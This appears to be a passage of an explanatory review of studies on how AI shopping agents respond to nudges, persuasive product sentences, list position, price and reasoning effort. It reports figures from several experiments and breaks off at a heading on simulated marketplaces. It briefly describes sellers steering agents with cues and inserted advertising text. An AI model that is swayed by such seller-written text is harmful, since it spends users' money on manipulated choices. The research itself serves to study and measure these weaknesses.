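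Comparing the average of 30 people to one model can also hide strong preferences among the people. Suppose half of the participants always buy the cheaper product, and the other half always buy the more expensive one because they think it will last longer. Price then determines every choice, but its average effect is zero. A model is more like one shopper who makes all 1,500 choices, so its preferences don't cancel out. Each participant made 50 choices, which is enough to check roughly how much individuals differed, but the published comparison uses only the average.

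Careless clicking would also produce small effects, so they are not evidence of good shopping. Online participants who don't have to use the product have less reason to choose carefully. The study has no independent measure of which product was better, so it shows that agents and people choose differently, but not which choose better.

### A game with a score

The same group also studied nudges, which are changes in how options appear that steer a choice without removing any option. This work avoids the last problem by using a game with points. Each column of a grid is a basket, and each row is a type of prize with a known value. The cells show how many of each prize a basket contains, but they start hidden. The player spends points to uncover cells, then picks a basket. Because every basket has a score, the researchers can tell when following a nudge was a good idea.

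*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared 14 models with people who had played the game in an earlier study. One nudge offered a default basket, chosen by a simple rule that tends to find good ones. People took this basket 51% of the time when nothing marked it as the default and 88% of the time when it was offered as the default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took the default every time, which did not hurt their scores. With a default on offer, people averaged 175 points and nearly all the models averaged between 175 and 179.

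The clearer mistakes came with suggestions, because the game suggested a basket at random and uncovered one of its best cells for free. People accepted early suggestions 35% of the time. Eight of the models accepted significantly more often, and most models then earned less than people did. (Many of them also earned less without suggestions, so the nudge explains only part of the gap.)

Models can earn similar scores while playing differently. Without a default, GPT-3.5 Turbo earned 146 points and rarely uncovered any cells, while GPT-4o Mini earned 143 and often spent points to uncover whole rows. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, use cases like this to argue that developers should test agents by changing their surroundings and observing how they react, instead of only counting successes.

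Testing newer models changed the paper's conclusion. The first full version, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), covered eight models, none newer than o3 Mini, and found that neither step-by-step prompts nor examples of human play eliminated the hypersensitivity. The 2026 version added six models. Four of them, GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not differ significantly from people on defaults or suggestions. GPT-5's result depended on reasoning. At the minimal reasoning setting, it accepted 99% of defaults and 64% of early suggestions. In the default game, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal, and medium about 100 times as much.

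GPT-5 and o3 therefore look much like people in the game, but in the shop with matched ratings and prices, a cue sentence shifted both models' choices by about 50 percentage points. The difference may arise because the value of a basket is easier to work out than that of a pair of headphones. It is also possible that people are just as easy to sway in the matched shop, since nobody has tested them there.

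### Newer models, pictures and preselected groceries

The published ABxLab results stop with the GPT-5 generation. The group's next study, *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models, but with pictures instead of sentences. The group used image software to make photos of products, hotels, houses and job candidates more appealing without changing the object or person shown. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose between versions, and gave 154 people similar choices to make.

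A single round of editing raised the models' choice rate for a picture by 20 to 40 percentage points over the original. People's rate rose by 26 to 32 points, depending on the set of pictures, so they were about as easy to sway as the models. Many further rounds, in which a model judged each new version, often added another 10 to 30 points for the models but at most 13 for people. Some edits added greenery or better furniture to a hotel room, which is a fair reason to prefer the room if the picture is accurate.

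Newer agents still followed cues closely in the grocery shop of Halimeh and colleagues, who tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. With reasoning switched off, the agents kept a preselected product 92% of the time and chose the one labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction 96% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if the cues had no effect. The researchers report that people in the original version of the experiment responded less. But the agents saw only a picture and a brief description of each product, so they had little besides the satisfaction label to go on. Preselection is not evidence of quality, so the 92% is harder to justify.

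### What one sentence about the user does

Shops will keep using such cues. Cherep says in Dolan's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (2026) that an attack on an agent can perhaps be detected and removed, but nudges "will always exist". Users can, however, change what they tell the agent.

In another ABxLab experiment, six models received a sentence or two about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user values highly-rated products." Other versions described a user who was willing to pay more for a better product, cared little about other customers' opinions, or distrusted expert recommendations.

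The models followed these descriptions almost completely. When the user distrusted experts, the effect of the cues nearly disappeared and sometimes reversed, while ratings and prices still influenced the choices. When the user valued experts highly, the models nearly always bought the product with the cue, and ratings and prices mostly stopped mattering. Descriptions of the user's attitude to price or ratings had much the same effect.

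The models gave ratings less weight when the description called for it, so their response to ratings looks more like a guess about an unknown user than a fixed bias. It may be a poor guess for many users, but they can correct it in a few words.

Allouah and colleagues had less success when they told agents to ignore a product's position, possibly because a model can identify and disregard a recommendation written on the page, whereas the effect of position isn't written anywhere. None of the user descriptions in ABxLab mentioned order, so it is unclear whether a strong preference would also reduce the bias toward the second tab.

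An agent may take its user too literally. Someone on a tight budget would usually still pay 50 cents more for much better headphones, but an agent that treats the budget as a rule may buy the cheaper pair. An instruction that includes the trade-off might work better, for example "keep it under $40, but pay up to $5 more for a clearly better rating with at least 100 reviews". The experiment tested only short, general descriptions, so it is not known whether agents would follow such a trade-off accurately.

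## Measuring an endorsement in money

A choice rate can't go above 100%, so it can't rank two cues that each get an option chosen nearly every time. Suppose a model always chooses headphones with an expert's recommendation over an identical pair at the same price, and does the same for headphones with a "best seller" line. One cue might stop working when the headphones that carry it cost $3 more, while the other still works at $25 more. The percentage-point effects in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* have the same ceiling.

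In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Felix Buecheler, Gerardo Berbeglia and Mingyu Guo added one sentence to the description of one of two matched headphones. GPT-4o chose that product in all 144 trials when the sentence called it a best seller with over 10,000 customers, and in 99% of trials when it mentioned a serial number printed on the housing. Because both rates were at or near the 100% ceiling, the two sentences would seem about equally persuasive in a test at equal prices. When the researchers raised the price of the product with the added sentence, GPT-4o switched to the other product at a premium of about 2% for the serial number and about 13% for the best-seller claim.

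### Raising the price until the choice is even

Each trial shows two product cards with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. The cue is a single sentence at the end of one description. The prompt says that a customer wants to buy such a product, and the model must recommend one by answering "Left" or "Right". The researchers then raise the price of the product with the cue by 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26%, and keep the other price fixed.

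The cue's *price-equivalent* is the premium at which the model chooses the two products equally often. If S(g) is the share of choices that go to the product with the cue when it costs a fraction g more, then

PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ 1/2 }.

Here "inf" means the smallest premium that brings the share down to one half.

S(g) averages over four layouts, since the cue can be on either product and the cued product can come first or second. Each layout gets six of the 24 trials for a given product pair and price. Six pairs make 144 trials per price, and eight prices make 1,152 trials per cue. The main study has 113,472 trials across seven models and two kinds of product, headphones and coffee machines.

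The share rarely hits exactly 50% at one of the eight prices, so the researchers draw a straight line between the two prices on either side of it. Suppose a model chooses the product with the cue 56% of the time at a 12% premium and 41% of the time at 18%. Then

PE = 12 + 6 × (56 − 50) / (56 − 41) = 14.4%,

or about $19 on $130 headphones. If the share is still above half at the highest price, the result is only a lower bound. If it is already below half at equal prices, the cue puts the model off, and the method does not measure by how much.

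Chu and Hou also put a money value on authority claims, equivalent to a 15.3% discount, but they did so by matching win rates from two separate experiments. Here the cue is traded off against price within the same choice.

Some of the effect might come from simply having an extra sentence. To check, the researchers put a neutral sentence on both cards, and the price-equivalent was only 0.9%. When the best-seller line competed against a neutral sentence of the same length, it was still worth 10.6%, so most of its value comes from its meaning. Neutral sentences are surprisingly hard to write. A line about recyclable packaging passed screening by another language model but still commanded a premium.

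### What each sentence is worth to GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the only text model tested with the full set of cues. For each cue, the table shows how often GPT-4o chose the headphones with that cue when prices were equal, and the cue's price-equivalent for both kinds of product.

| Cue | Chosen at equal price | Headphones | Coffee machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A popular choice" | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
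| Over 1,000 customers | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| #1 best-selling, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by audio (or coffee) experts | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the other card: 1 in 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% | over 26% |
| Serial number printed on the housing | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

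The researchers treat anything below 3% as too small to measure reliably, and the effects of the scarcity claim and the serial number both fall below that threshold. Claims about popularity are worth almost nothing unless they say "best-selling" and give a figure of 10,000. Because the wording and the figure changed together, we can't tell which made the difference.

Two cues can rank in one order by choice rate and in the opposite order by the price premium needed to cancel them. At equal prices, a product with a scarcity cue was chosen 95% of the time, and one with the wording about keeping the product was chosen 72% of the time. But a premium of 1.6% cancelled the effect of scarcity, while it took 22.3% to cancel the effect of the wording about keeping the product.

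This can happen because a cue can change how strongly the model responds to price. With no cue on either card, each extra percentage point on the price reduced GPT-4o's odds of choosing the more expensive product by about two thirds. With the best-seller line, it reduced them by about a quarter, and with the keep/return sentences by only about a tenth. GPT-4o's preference for the product that buyers keep started out weaker than its preference for the best-seller, but it shrank much more slowly as the price rose.

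In this test both cards carried a sentence, one favourable and one unfavourable. The 22.3% therefore combines a premium for the favourable wording with a penalty for the unfavourable wording, so it is not quite comparable with the other figures.

A seller might use several cues at once. Buecheler and colleagues tested every combination of a popularity claim, a recommendation from a store associate and a scarcity claim on GPT-4o, and found that the value of a combination was roughly the sum of the values of its cues. They used six product pairs, which are too few to rule out moderate departures from that sum. The pattern may also not hold for other models, since Claude became less likely to choose Chu and Hou's invented brand when the brand's description combined a clinical trial with claims of popularity.

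Sellers can also use the method to choose the most valuable sentence. For five of the headphone pairs, the researchers priced nine candidate sentences, picked the most valuable one and measured it again in new trials. It was an expert recommendation for all five pairs and was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine.

### Experts in the wrong field

An expert recommendation affects GPT-4o's choices much more when the experts' field matches the product. A recommendation from "audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, hardly more than the serial number. A recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6% on the coffee machine.

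Jev, the commercial decision model, reacted more strongly to the mismatch. In 144 trials at equal prices, it never chose the coffee machine that audio experts recommended. Audio experts have no special knowledge of coffee, so ignoring their recommendation is sensible. It is harder to justify counting it against the machine, although an odd endorsement might be a sign of a careless listing.

So GPT-4o takes some account of what an endorser is likely to know. This is a fairly easy test, because the word "audio" stands out in an endorsement of a coffee machine. An endorser from a neighbouring field, such as a chef, would be a harder test.

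### Why the same sentence is worth 19.8% to one model and 1.6% to another

The table compares how models choose between headphones. The second column comes from a test without cues, in which two products were identical except that one cost 10% more. The last three columns give price-equivalents.

| Model | Chose the product costing 10% more | Expert cue, chosen at equal price | Expert cue | #1 best-selling | 9 in 10 keep it |
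| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 100% | 19.8% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 100% | 8.4% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 75% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 78% | 4.0% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 100% | 14.0% | 15.1% | 0.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | 89% | 1.9% | over 110% | over 110% |
| Jev | 0% | 100% | 1.5% | 15.4% | 0.0% |

A price-equivalent depends on two things, the pull of the cue and the model's sensitivity to price. Under the logit choice rule, if the cue adds δ to a product's utility and each percentage point of premium takes away λ, the two cancel at

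PE = δ / λ.

A small price-equivalent can mean a weak cue or a model that is very sensitive to price. The experts' endorsement did influence Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the endorsed product 75% of the time at equal prices, or odds of 3 to 1. A premium of 1.6%, about $2 on $130 headphones, was enough to make the odds even. Under the logit rule, each extra 1% on the price roughly halved the odds of choosing the endorsed product.

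Claude's steep response to price only partly explains its 1.6%, though the researchers attribute the figure to it. GPT-4o was just as sensitive to price in the test without cues, yet its figure is 12 times as high. The recommendation must also have influenced GPT-4o more than it influenced Claude. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the experts' product every time.

Jev is the best example of why this method is useful. Both Jev and GPT-4o always chose the experts' product when prices were equal, and almost never chose a product that cost 10% more when there was no cue. But the recommendation offset a price difference of 19.8% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for Jev.

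Nova Micro's huge price-equivalents show mainly that it is insensitive to price. It still chose the best-selling product about 70% of the time at more than double the price. But it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price difference was 10%, and no less often when it was 80%.

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product that was running out 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet chose it only 19% of the time. Low stock apparently made Claude less likely to choose a product. For every model in the table, scarcity offset a price premium of at most 2%.

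Newer models also differ greatly in how much they care about price. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models choose between real New York hotels with varying prices and fitted the logit rule to their choices. The weight on price was over 17 times as large for GPT-5.4 as for Qwen3 30B-A3B. Kireyev converts the weight on guest reviews into dollars with the same kind of ratio:

value of one review point = (weight on review score / weight on log price) × $250,

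where $250 is a typical price for a night. One extra point on the ten-point review scale was worth $107 to GPT-5.4, $222 to GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 to GPT-5.4 Nano. Earlier studies of human travellers put it between zero and about $61, though they used other methods and other hotels. If an expert's recommendation had the same pull on all three GPT-5.4 models, it too could have a different money value in each.

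### The price of being listed first

The same method can measure the effect of a product's position on the page in money. When choosing between two identical products at the same price, every model took the first one nearly every time, so choice rates alone would make the effect of position look equal across models. The researchers then raised the price of the first product until the model chose it only half the time.

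| Model | Value of the first position | On $130 headphones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | $1.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% | $2.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | $4.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | $18.20 |
| Nova Micro | over 80% | over $104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | over 80% | over $104 |

For the models that respond to price, the first position is little more than a tiebreaker. Position mattered more relative to price on the mock shopping page with eight products, where a place in the top row affected Claude Sonnet 4's choices about as much as halving the price. This is probably because the two products here differed only in price, and a difference has a much larger effect when nothing else varies, as the tests on that page also showed. The experiments also used different versions of Claude, which may explain part of the gap.

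The first position is worth more when the product also has a cue such as an expert endorsement. GPT-4o accepted a premium of 25.7% for the product endorsed by experts when it came first and 13.1% when it came second. Position contributed roughly half of that gap, or 6.3 points, compared with 1.0% when there was no cue. A platform that sells the top position to a seller with a strong endorsement may therefore be selling something more valuable than separate tests of position and endorsement would show.

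Some models choose by position so consistently that their other preferences can't be measured in money. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product in about 97% of trials, so the researchers left it out of their comparisons between models. Five of the 28 models Kireyev tested chose the first hotel at least 88% of the time. All five were small models with downloadable weights.

Averaged over both orders, a model that always picks the first option looks perfectly indifferent, so the two orders have to be examined separately.

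### How exact the percentages are

The price-equivalents are precise enough to distinguish a cue worth 2% from one worth 20%, but not one worth 13% from one worth 17%. Each is based on only six product pairs, and the results vary a lot between pairs. For GPT-4o, the best-seller line was worth 10.0% on one pair of headphones, 19.1% on another and more than 26% on a third.

The single published figure for Claude Sonnet, 1.6%, leaves out even more variation. The expert recommendation was worth nothing on some headphones and over 26% on others, with a median of 4.0%. The published figure is lower than the median because the researchers average the choices over all six pairs before finding the crossing point, and the pairs on which Claude stopped choosing the experts' product early pull that average down.

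Rewording the request also changed the results. In GPT-4o's recommendations, the value of the #1 best-selling claim varied from 16.4% to 24.7% across four wordings with the same meaning, and under one of them the weaker best-seller claim became worth more than the keep/return sentences. The four popularity claims ranked in the same order under all four wordings. Jev was more sensitive to presentation. When it received the same product cards as structured data instead of text, the value of the weaker best-seller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%.

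With one exception, each type of cue in the main comparison appeared in a single wording, so the low value of "Only a few left in stock" does not show that scarcity claims in general have little effect on GPT-4o. Headphones and coffee machines are also both durable electrical goods, and a recommendation could be worth much more for a hotel or a face cream, which are harder to judge from a list of specifications.

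The money value also depends on the shopper, and the prompt said nothing about the customer's budget. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose hotel rooms for a user and estimated how much the models would pay for features such as a harbour view. The amounts were lower when the user was a student travelling cheaply and higher when the user's company was paying. *Seeing Like a Shopper* found that newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, respond to price when the prompt describes a budget shopper. Describing the customer that way would probably lower the price-equivalent of an endorsement, although nobody has tested this.

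When Kireyev had five models write out their reasoning before choosing a hotel, the dollar value of a review point fell in all of them. For Phi-4 Mini, it fell from $1,020 to $147. GPT-4o had to recommend headphones in a single word, so its price-equivalents may not apply to an agent that reasons first.

GPT-4o is also an old model. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 but keep it available to developers, and the researchers collected their data that summer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more recent, and the cues were worth much less in its choices, but one newer model from another company isn't enough to show that newer models in general are harder to sway.

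### When the premium is justified

A price-equivalent measures how much an endorsement influences a choice, and a true endorsement may deserve some influence. To justify the premium, the endorsement would have to be worth at least that much to the buyer. Suppose good headphones are worth their $130 price to the buyer and bad ones are worth nothing. Paying 19.8% more, about $26, then makes sense only if the experts' recommendation lowers the chance of getting a bad pair by at least about 20 percentage points. If good headphones are worth $260 to the buyer, 10 points are enough.

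Both figures look high for this experiment. In the published example, both products have 4.4 stars from 4,400 ratings, so it is unlikely that a large share of pairs are bad. The recommendation also comes from the seller and doesn't name the experts, so GPT-4o probably gives it too much weight. Claude's premium of about $2 is easier to defend, but it would be too low if real experts had tested both products and found a clear difference.

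A platform's own badge can be better evidence than what a seller writes. Platform Papers' *One Badge, Many Winners* describes a field experiment with nearly 600,000 users of a freelancing website. The site awarded its badge using a formula that included price, average rating and number of completed orders. Like the "Overall Pick" badge, it should affect a choice only to the extent that it adds information to the ratings already on the page.

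GPT-4o's clearest error in the study involves the keep/return sentences. If nine in ten buyers keep a product, one in ten returns it, so both cards state the same fact. Yet GPT-4o would have the customer pay up to $29 more for $130 headphones because of the wording. It showed no preference, however, between "4.8 out of 5" and "9.6 out of 10", or between "25%" and "1 in 4".

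## Whether more reasoning removes position bias in shopping agents

Most models in the shopping experiments so far chose quickly. GPT-4o recommended headphones in a single word, and Allouah and colleagues left reasoning models out of some of their tests because they respond slowly. Newer models can write a long chain of reasoning before they buy, and developers can usually set how much they reason. If position bias comes from hasty choices, more reasoning should reduce it. More reasoning mostly does reduce it on multiple-choice questions with a right answer, but a shopping agent also has to decide which products to look at.

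### Opening a listing and choosing it

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. They looked separately at which listings an agent inspects and which one it then chooses. If an agent buys only products it has inspected, then for any listing j

P(buy j) = P(inspect j) × P(choose j | inspected j).

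Position can affect both which listings an agent inspects and which of those it chooses. Suppose an agent inspects the first listing in 90% of sessions and a middle one in 60%, and buys each product in 20% of the sessions in which it inspects the listing. It buys the first product in 18% of all sessions and the middle one in 12%, even though it compares the products it has seen without bias. Better reasoning about those products would not help the middle seller, whose listing the agent doesn't open in 40% of sessions.

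The agents searched more extensively than people, who inspected only about two products per search in earlier field studies. Like people, the agents were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, but the effect was smaller. Unlike people, they inspected the middle listings least. This resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which a model uses information in the middle of a long text less than information at either end.

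Position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort also reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. Wadi and Ma conclude that what a listing displays may matter more than its position once agents do the searching, and that an agent's exposure to position bias depends on its configuration. This is the best evidence that more reasoning reduces position bias in shopping agents specifically. But it shows only a reduction, in five models, and the comparison with people is less direct than if both had shopped on the same pages.

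*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that people showed a stronger position bias than the AI agents when the options appeared in random order.

Opening the top results first is sometimes reasonable. If a shop sorts its listings by how well they match the request, an agent that starts at the top and stops at a good product saves time and money. The habit is a problem when the shop sells the top positions, or when a better product further down would have been worth a few more page views.

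### Five hotels and twelve models

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, tested the second step alone. They put a traveller's request and all the details of five invented hotels in the prompt, and asked each model to recommend one hotel. For each hotel they randomised the guest rating, number and age of reviews, price, chain membership, eco-certificate, replies from management and place in the list. The design had 3,024 choices for each of 12 models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to Claude Fable 5.

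Averaged over the models, the shares of recommendations for hotels in second to fifth place were 2.1, 2.4, 3.6 and 3.7 percentage points lower than the share for the hotel in first place. Since the five shares add up to 100%, the first hotel got about 22.3% and the fifth about 18.7%, compared with 20% each in an even split. For comparison, raising the guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 added 31.6 points, and raising the price from $129 to $249 took away 30.0.

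Gemini 2.0 Flash differed sharply from the average, favouring the first position by about 26 percentage points, while most of the other models were nearly neutral. If the first position had a similar advantage over each of the other four, the hotel listed there got about 41% of Gemini's recommendations and each of the others about 15%.

A rough calculation shows how much this one model matters. The first hotel's average lead over the other four places was 2.9 points. With 12 models counting about equally, Gemini 2.0 Flash contributes 26 / 12, or 2.2 points of that. The other 11 models then average

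(12 × 2.9 − 26) / 11 = 0.8 points.

So the average of 2.9 describes neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor a typical model among the other 11. Baig and colleagues convert this average into a price and find that the first place is worth $11.70 a night (95% interval $8.60 to $14.90). If all the models were equally sensitive to price, the first place would be worth about $3 a night with the other 11 models and over $100 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A hotel that appears first therefore gains almost nothing or a great deal, depending on which assistant the traveller uses.

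On the mock shopping page, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to choose a product that was 1% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones only 2.8% of the time. Yet its choices depend heavily on position when one hotel is cheaper and another is better rated, so carelessness alone doesn't explain its position bias.

The small effects in the other models are not clearly due to progress either, because the group includes old and small models as well as recent ones. The audit also shows little about reasoning. The models normally named a hotel first, then gave a reason in one or two sentences. In a smaller test, Baig and colleagues asked for the reason first, which changed the measured effects by at most 0.8 points. This is weak evidence about high reasoning effort, because a reasoning model writes far more than two sentences. The reasons would not have alerted a user to position bias, since at most 0.7%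 mentioned the hotel's place in the list.

### What passing an order test means

Before estimating how each of the 28 models in *PriceBench* weighs price against quality, Kireyev tested it on 3,600 tasks, in both orders, to see how often it picked the first hotel. A model with no preference for a position scores 50%. Kireyev set aside any model that scored below 15% or above 85%, because he judged that it was hardly responding to the hotels.

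Twenty-three models passed, and the five that failed are the small open models mentioned earlier. Llama 3.2 1B took the first hotel every time, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 0.6B did so about 99% of the time, and two 8B versions of Llama did so 88.2% of the time. Size does not fully explain the failures, because some smaller models passed. Any cut-off between 80.7% and 88.2% would give the same result, since no model's rate fell between those values.

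These results are for temperature zero. When Kireyev added randomness, four of the five models still chose the first hotel at least 89% of the time. Qwen3 0.6B chose it only 52% of the time, but its choices then had little to do with price or quality and were close to guessing.

A pass does not mean that a model is free of position bias. Mistral-Nemo 12B passed with 80.7%, and the larger Qwen3 models passed with around 20%, which means they favoured the hotel that came second. To see how much bias the range allows, take a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Let F be the share of hotel pairs on which it picks the first position in both orders, and S the share on which it picks the second in both. On the rest it sticks to one hotel and so picks the first position half the time. Its score is

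r = F + (1 − F − S) / 2, and therefore F − S = 2r − 1.

With r at 80.7%, position must decide at least 61% of the pairs. At the 85% limit, it would decide at least 70%. A score of 50% would not rule out bias, because F and S could both be large and cancel out.

The test suits Kireyev's purpose because running every task in both orders lets him estimate a model's hotel preferences even if it leans moderately towards one position. A user who books only once doesn't get this correction. In a further test with five hotels, three of the models that had passed chose the first hotel listed only 2% to 10% of the time. An even spread would be 20%, so these models seem to avoid that position.

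Kireyev also had five models reason in writing before choosing, but all five had already passed. *PriceBench* therefore can't show whether reasoning would stop a model from always taking the first option.

### Preselected products and satisfaction labels

In their grocery experiment, Halimeh and colleagues tested their prediction that more reasoning would weaken the effect of preselecting a product and strengthen the effect of a label saying that a product has the highest customer satisfaction. They based this prediction on dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic mode and a slow, reflective one. Preselection works on the automatic mode because keeping the product takes no thought, while the label works only on someone who takes in what it says.

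Half of their 3,600 agents had reasoning switched off, and the other half had high reasoning effort. To check that the setting had an effect, the researchers had the same models count letters in words, and high effort raised their accuracy from 80.3% to 99.3%. The table shows how often the agents chose the target. The target was the product that the nudge favoured, or a random product when there was no nudge.

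| Condition | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No nudge | 50% | 49% |
| Target preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Target has the satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Both predictions held, but the changes were small compared with the effects of the nudges. High reasoning halved the odds of keeping the preselected product, but the agents still kept it 86% of the time. The satisfaction label could hardly become more effective, since agents already followed it 96% of the time with reasoning off.

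The average is misleading here too. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning lowered the share of preselected products from 84% to 48%, which removes the effect completely. That 36-point drop alone would lower a simple average of the six models by six points, which is approximately the whole drop in the table (the table's figures come from a fitted statistical model). Reasoning strengthened the label's effect mainly in the smaller models. GPT-5.4 mini went from 91% to 99%, while GPT-5.4 showed no such increase.

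Dual-process theory could explain these results, but so could a tendency for reasoning to make a model rely more on information and less on everything else. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the reflective nudge (the satisfaction label) gives the agent information about the product and the automatic one (the preselection) does not. Testing a label that takes thought to process but contains no information about quality would distinguish between them.

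On either account, position is the same kind of cue as preselection, so reasoning should weaken its effect, as Wadi and Ma found. Halimeh and colleagues did not measure this, since they randomised the products' positions to keep order from affecting the results. Both accounts also predict that reasoning offers little protection against a false claim that looks like information. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, found that higher reasoning effort generally made agents more vulnerable to one kind of steering by inserted advertising text.

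### Where more reasoning did not help

Several other results from 2026 count against reasoning as a general remedy for position bias. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5 answered 18 dilemmas 40 times each at every effort setting. Higher settings changed how often the model reasoned visibly, but did not detectably change its choices or how closely they followed position. Dilemmas have no right answer that reasoning could find, and neither does a choice between two products that suit the user equally well.

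When language models act as judges, more reasoning effort can reduce position bias, but only up to a point. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that one measure of position bias in GPT-OSS-20B fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort. The four small models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* mostly became more biased when they explained their reasoning first.

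*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that, in tests with up to 160 options, models' preference for early positions grew with the length of the list. The preference persisted when the researchers numbered the options in reverse, so the models were responding to the order and not to low numbers. The tests did not involve shopping, but an agent that receives all of a shop's search results in one prompt could have the same problem.

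*The Default Trap* (2026) reports the largest recent effects in agents with tools. It tested three models on retail and airline tasks, and reversing the list of options changed how often they picked a given option by 63 to 98 percentage points. Position effects of the size measured in 2025 clearly persist. But when the agent had a plan that pointed to one of the options, the plan shifted its choices by 97 to 100 points in either order, almost completely outweighing the effect of order.

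### Why the effects differ so much in size

The same position bias can change an option's chance of being chosen by very different amounts, depending on how close the options are in utility. Suppose first place adds 0.7 to an option's utility. Under the logit choice rule, moving into first place raises an option that is otherwise equal to its only rival from 50% to 67%, a gain of 17 points. An option that is 3 units behind rises from 5% to 9%, a gain of only 4. Baig and colleagues randomised seven features of each hotel, so one hotel was often well ahead of the rest, and this alone would keep the effects they measured small in percentage points.

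Converting position into money removes part of this problem. The hotels cost $189 on average, so $11.70 is about 6% of the price.

| Study | Options | What the agent knew about the user | Value of a better position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allouah and colleagues | Eight products in a screenshot | No particular requirements | 17% to 113% of the price (top row) |
| Baig and colleagues | Five hotels in text | Type of traveller and a priority | About 6% (first place) |
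| *A Cue's Hidden Price* | Two identical products in text | Wants to buy such a product | 1% to 3% in four models, 14% to over 80% in three |

The gaps remain large, and one likely reason is that the agents knew different things about the user. An agent that knows the user wants to save money will give up less of it for a position on the page. When Allouah and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 that the user was price sensitive, the value it placed on the top row fell from 105% of the price to 11%, close to the figure for hotels. In Baig and colleagues' main experiment, every prompt described the traveller, and the first place was worth $7.20 a night for a family on a budget but $18.80 for a business traveller who cared about convenience.

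Position bias also depends on the model. All seven models in the headphone experiment faced the same choices, but the value of the first position differed widely between them. Screenshots and longer lists may add to the effect on the mock shopping page. No experiment has varied the model, the number of options, the user's description and the reasoning effort together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

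### Reasoning as a remedy

More reasoning should help when the products really differ and the agent has been overlooking some of them or comparing them poorly. It is much less likely to help when the products are nearly tied, because there is no meaningful difference to find. It can also be expensive, as GPT-5's costs in the basket game showed.

Some of the benefit is available without more reasoning. If the agent neglects the middle of the list, ordinary software can fetch the details of every product on a shortlist, so the model doesn't have to choose which ones to open. Shuffling the shortlist for each request would not improve any single choice, but it would stop sellers from profiting by paying for first place. Judging by the price-sensitive shopper on the mock page, a sentence about what the user wants may help more than a higher effort setting.

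A developer's test for position bias has to use the same model and effort setting as the finished product. A bias as large as Gemini 2.0 Flash's would show up in a few dozen choices with the options in random order. Small biases take far more choices to detect. Baig and colleagues calculated that even with 3,024 choices per model, they could reliably detect a first-place advantage only if it was at least about 2.9 points.

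## Buying from the first seller to reply: effects on whole markets

In most of the shopping experiments so far, the agent saw all its options before choosing. When sellers answer a request one at a time, the buyer also has to decide whether to take an offer or wait for the next one. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace* and found that models mostly bought from whichever business proposed first.

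### From request to payment

The customers and businesses are invented, and a language model acts for each of them. A typical customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase goes through four steps:

1. The customer's agent searches and receives a list of businesses with short descriptions.
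2. It messages some of them to ask about prices, menus and amenities.
3. The business agents reply, and can send an order proposal with items, quantities and prices.
4. The customer's agent pays for the proposal it accepts.

The customer's utility from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and V is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met. F is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a suitable restaurant that charges $10 gives the customer 22 − 10 = $12 of utility. The same meal without the live music gives −$10, because a partial match counts for nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

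### First in the list and first to reply

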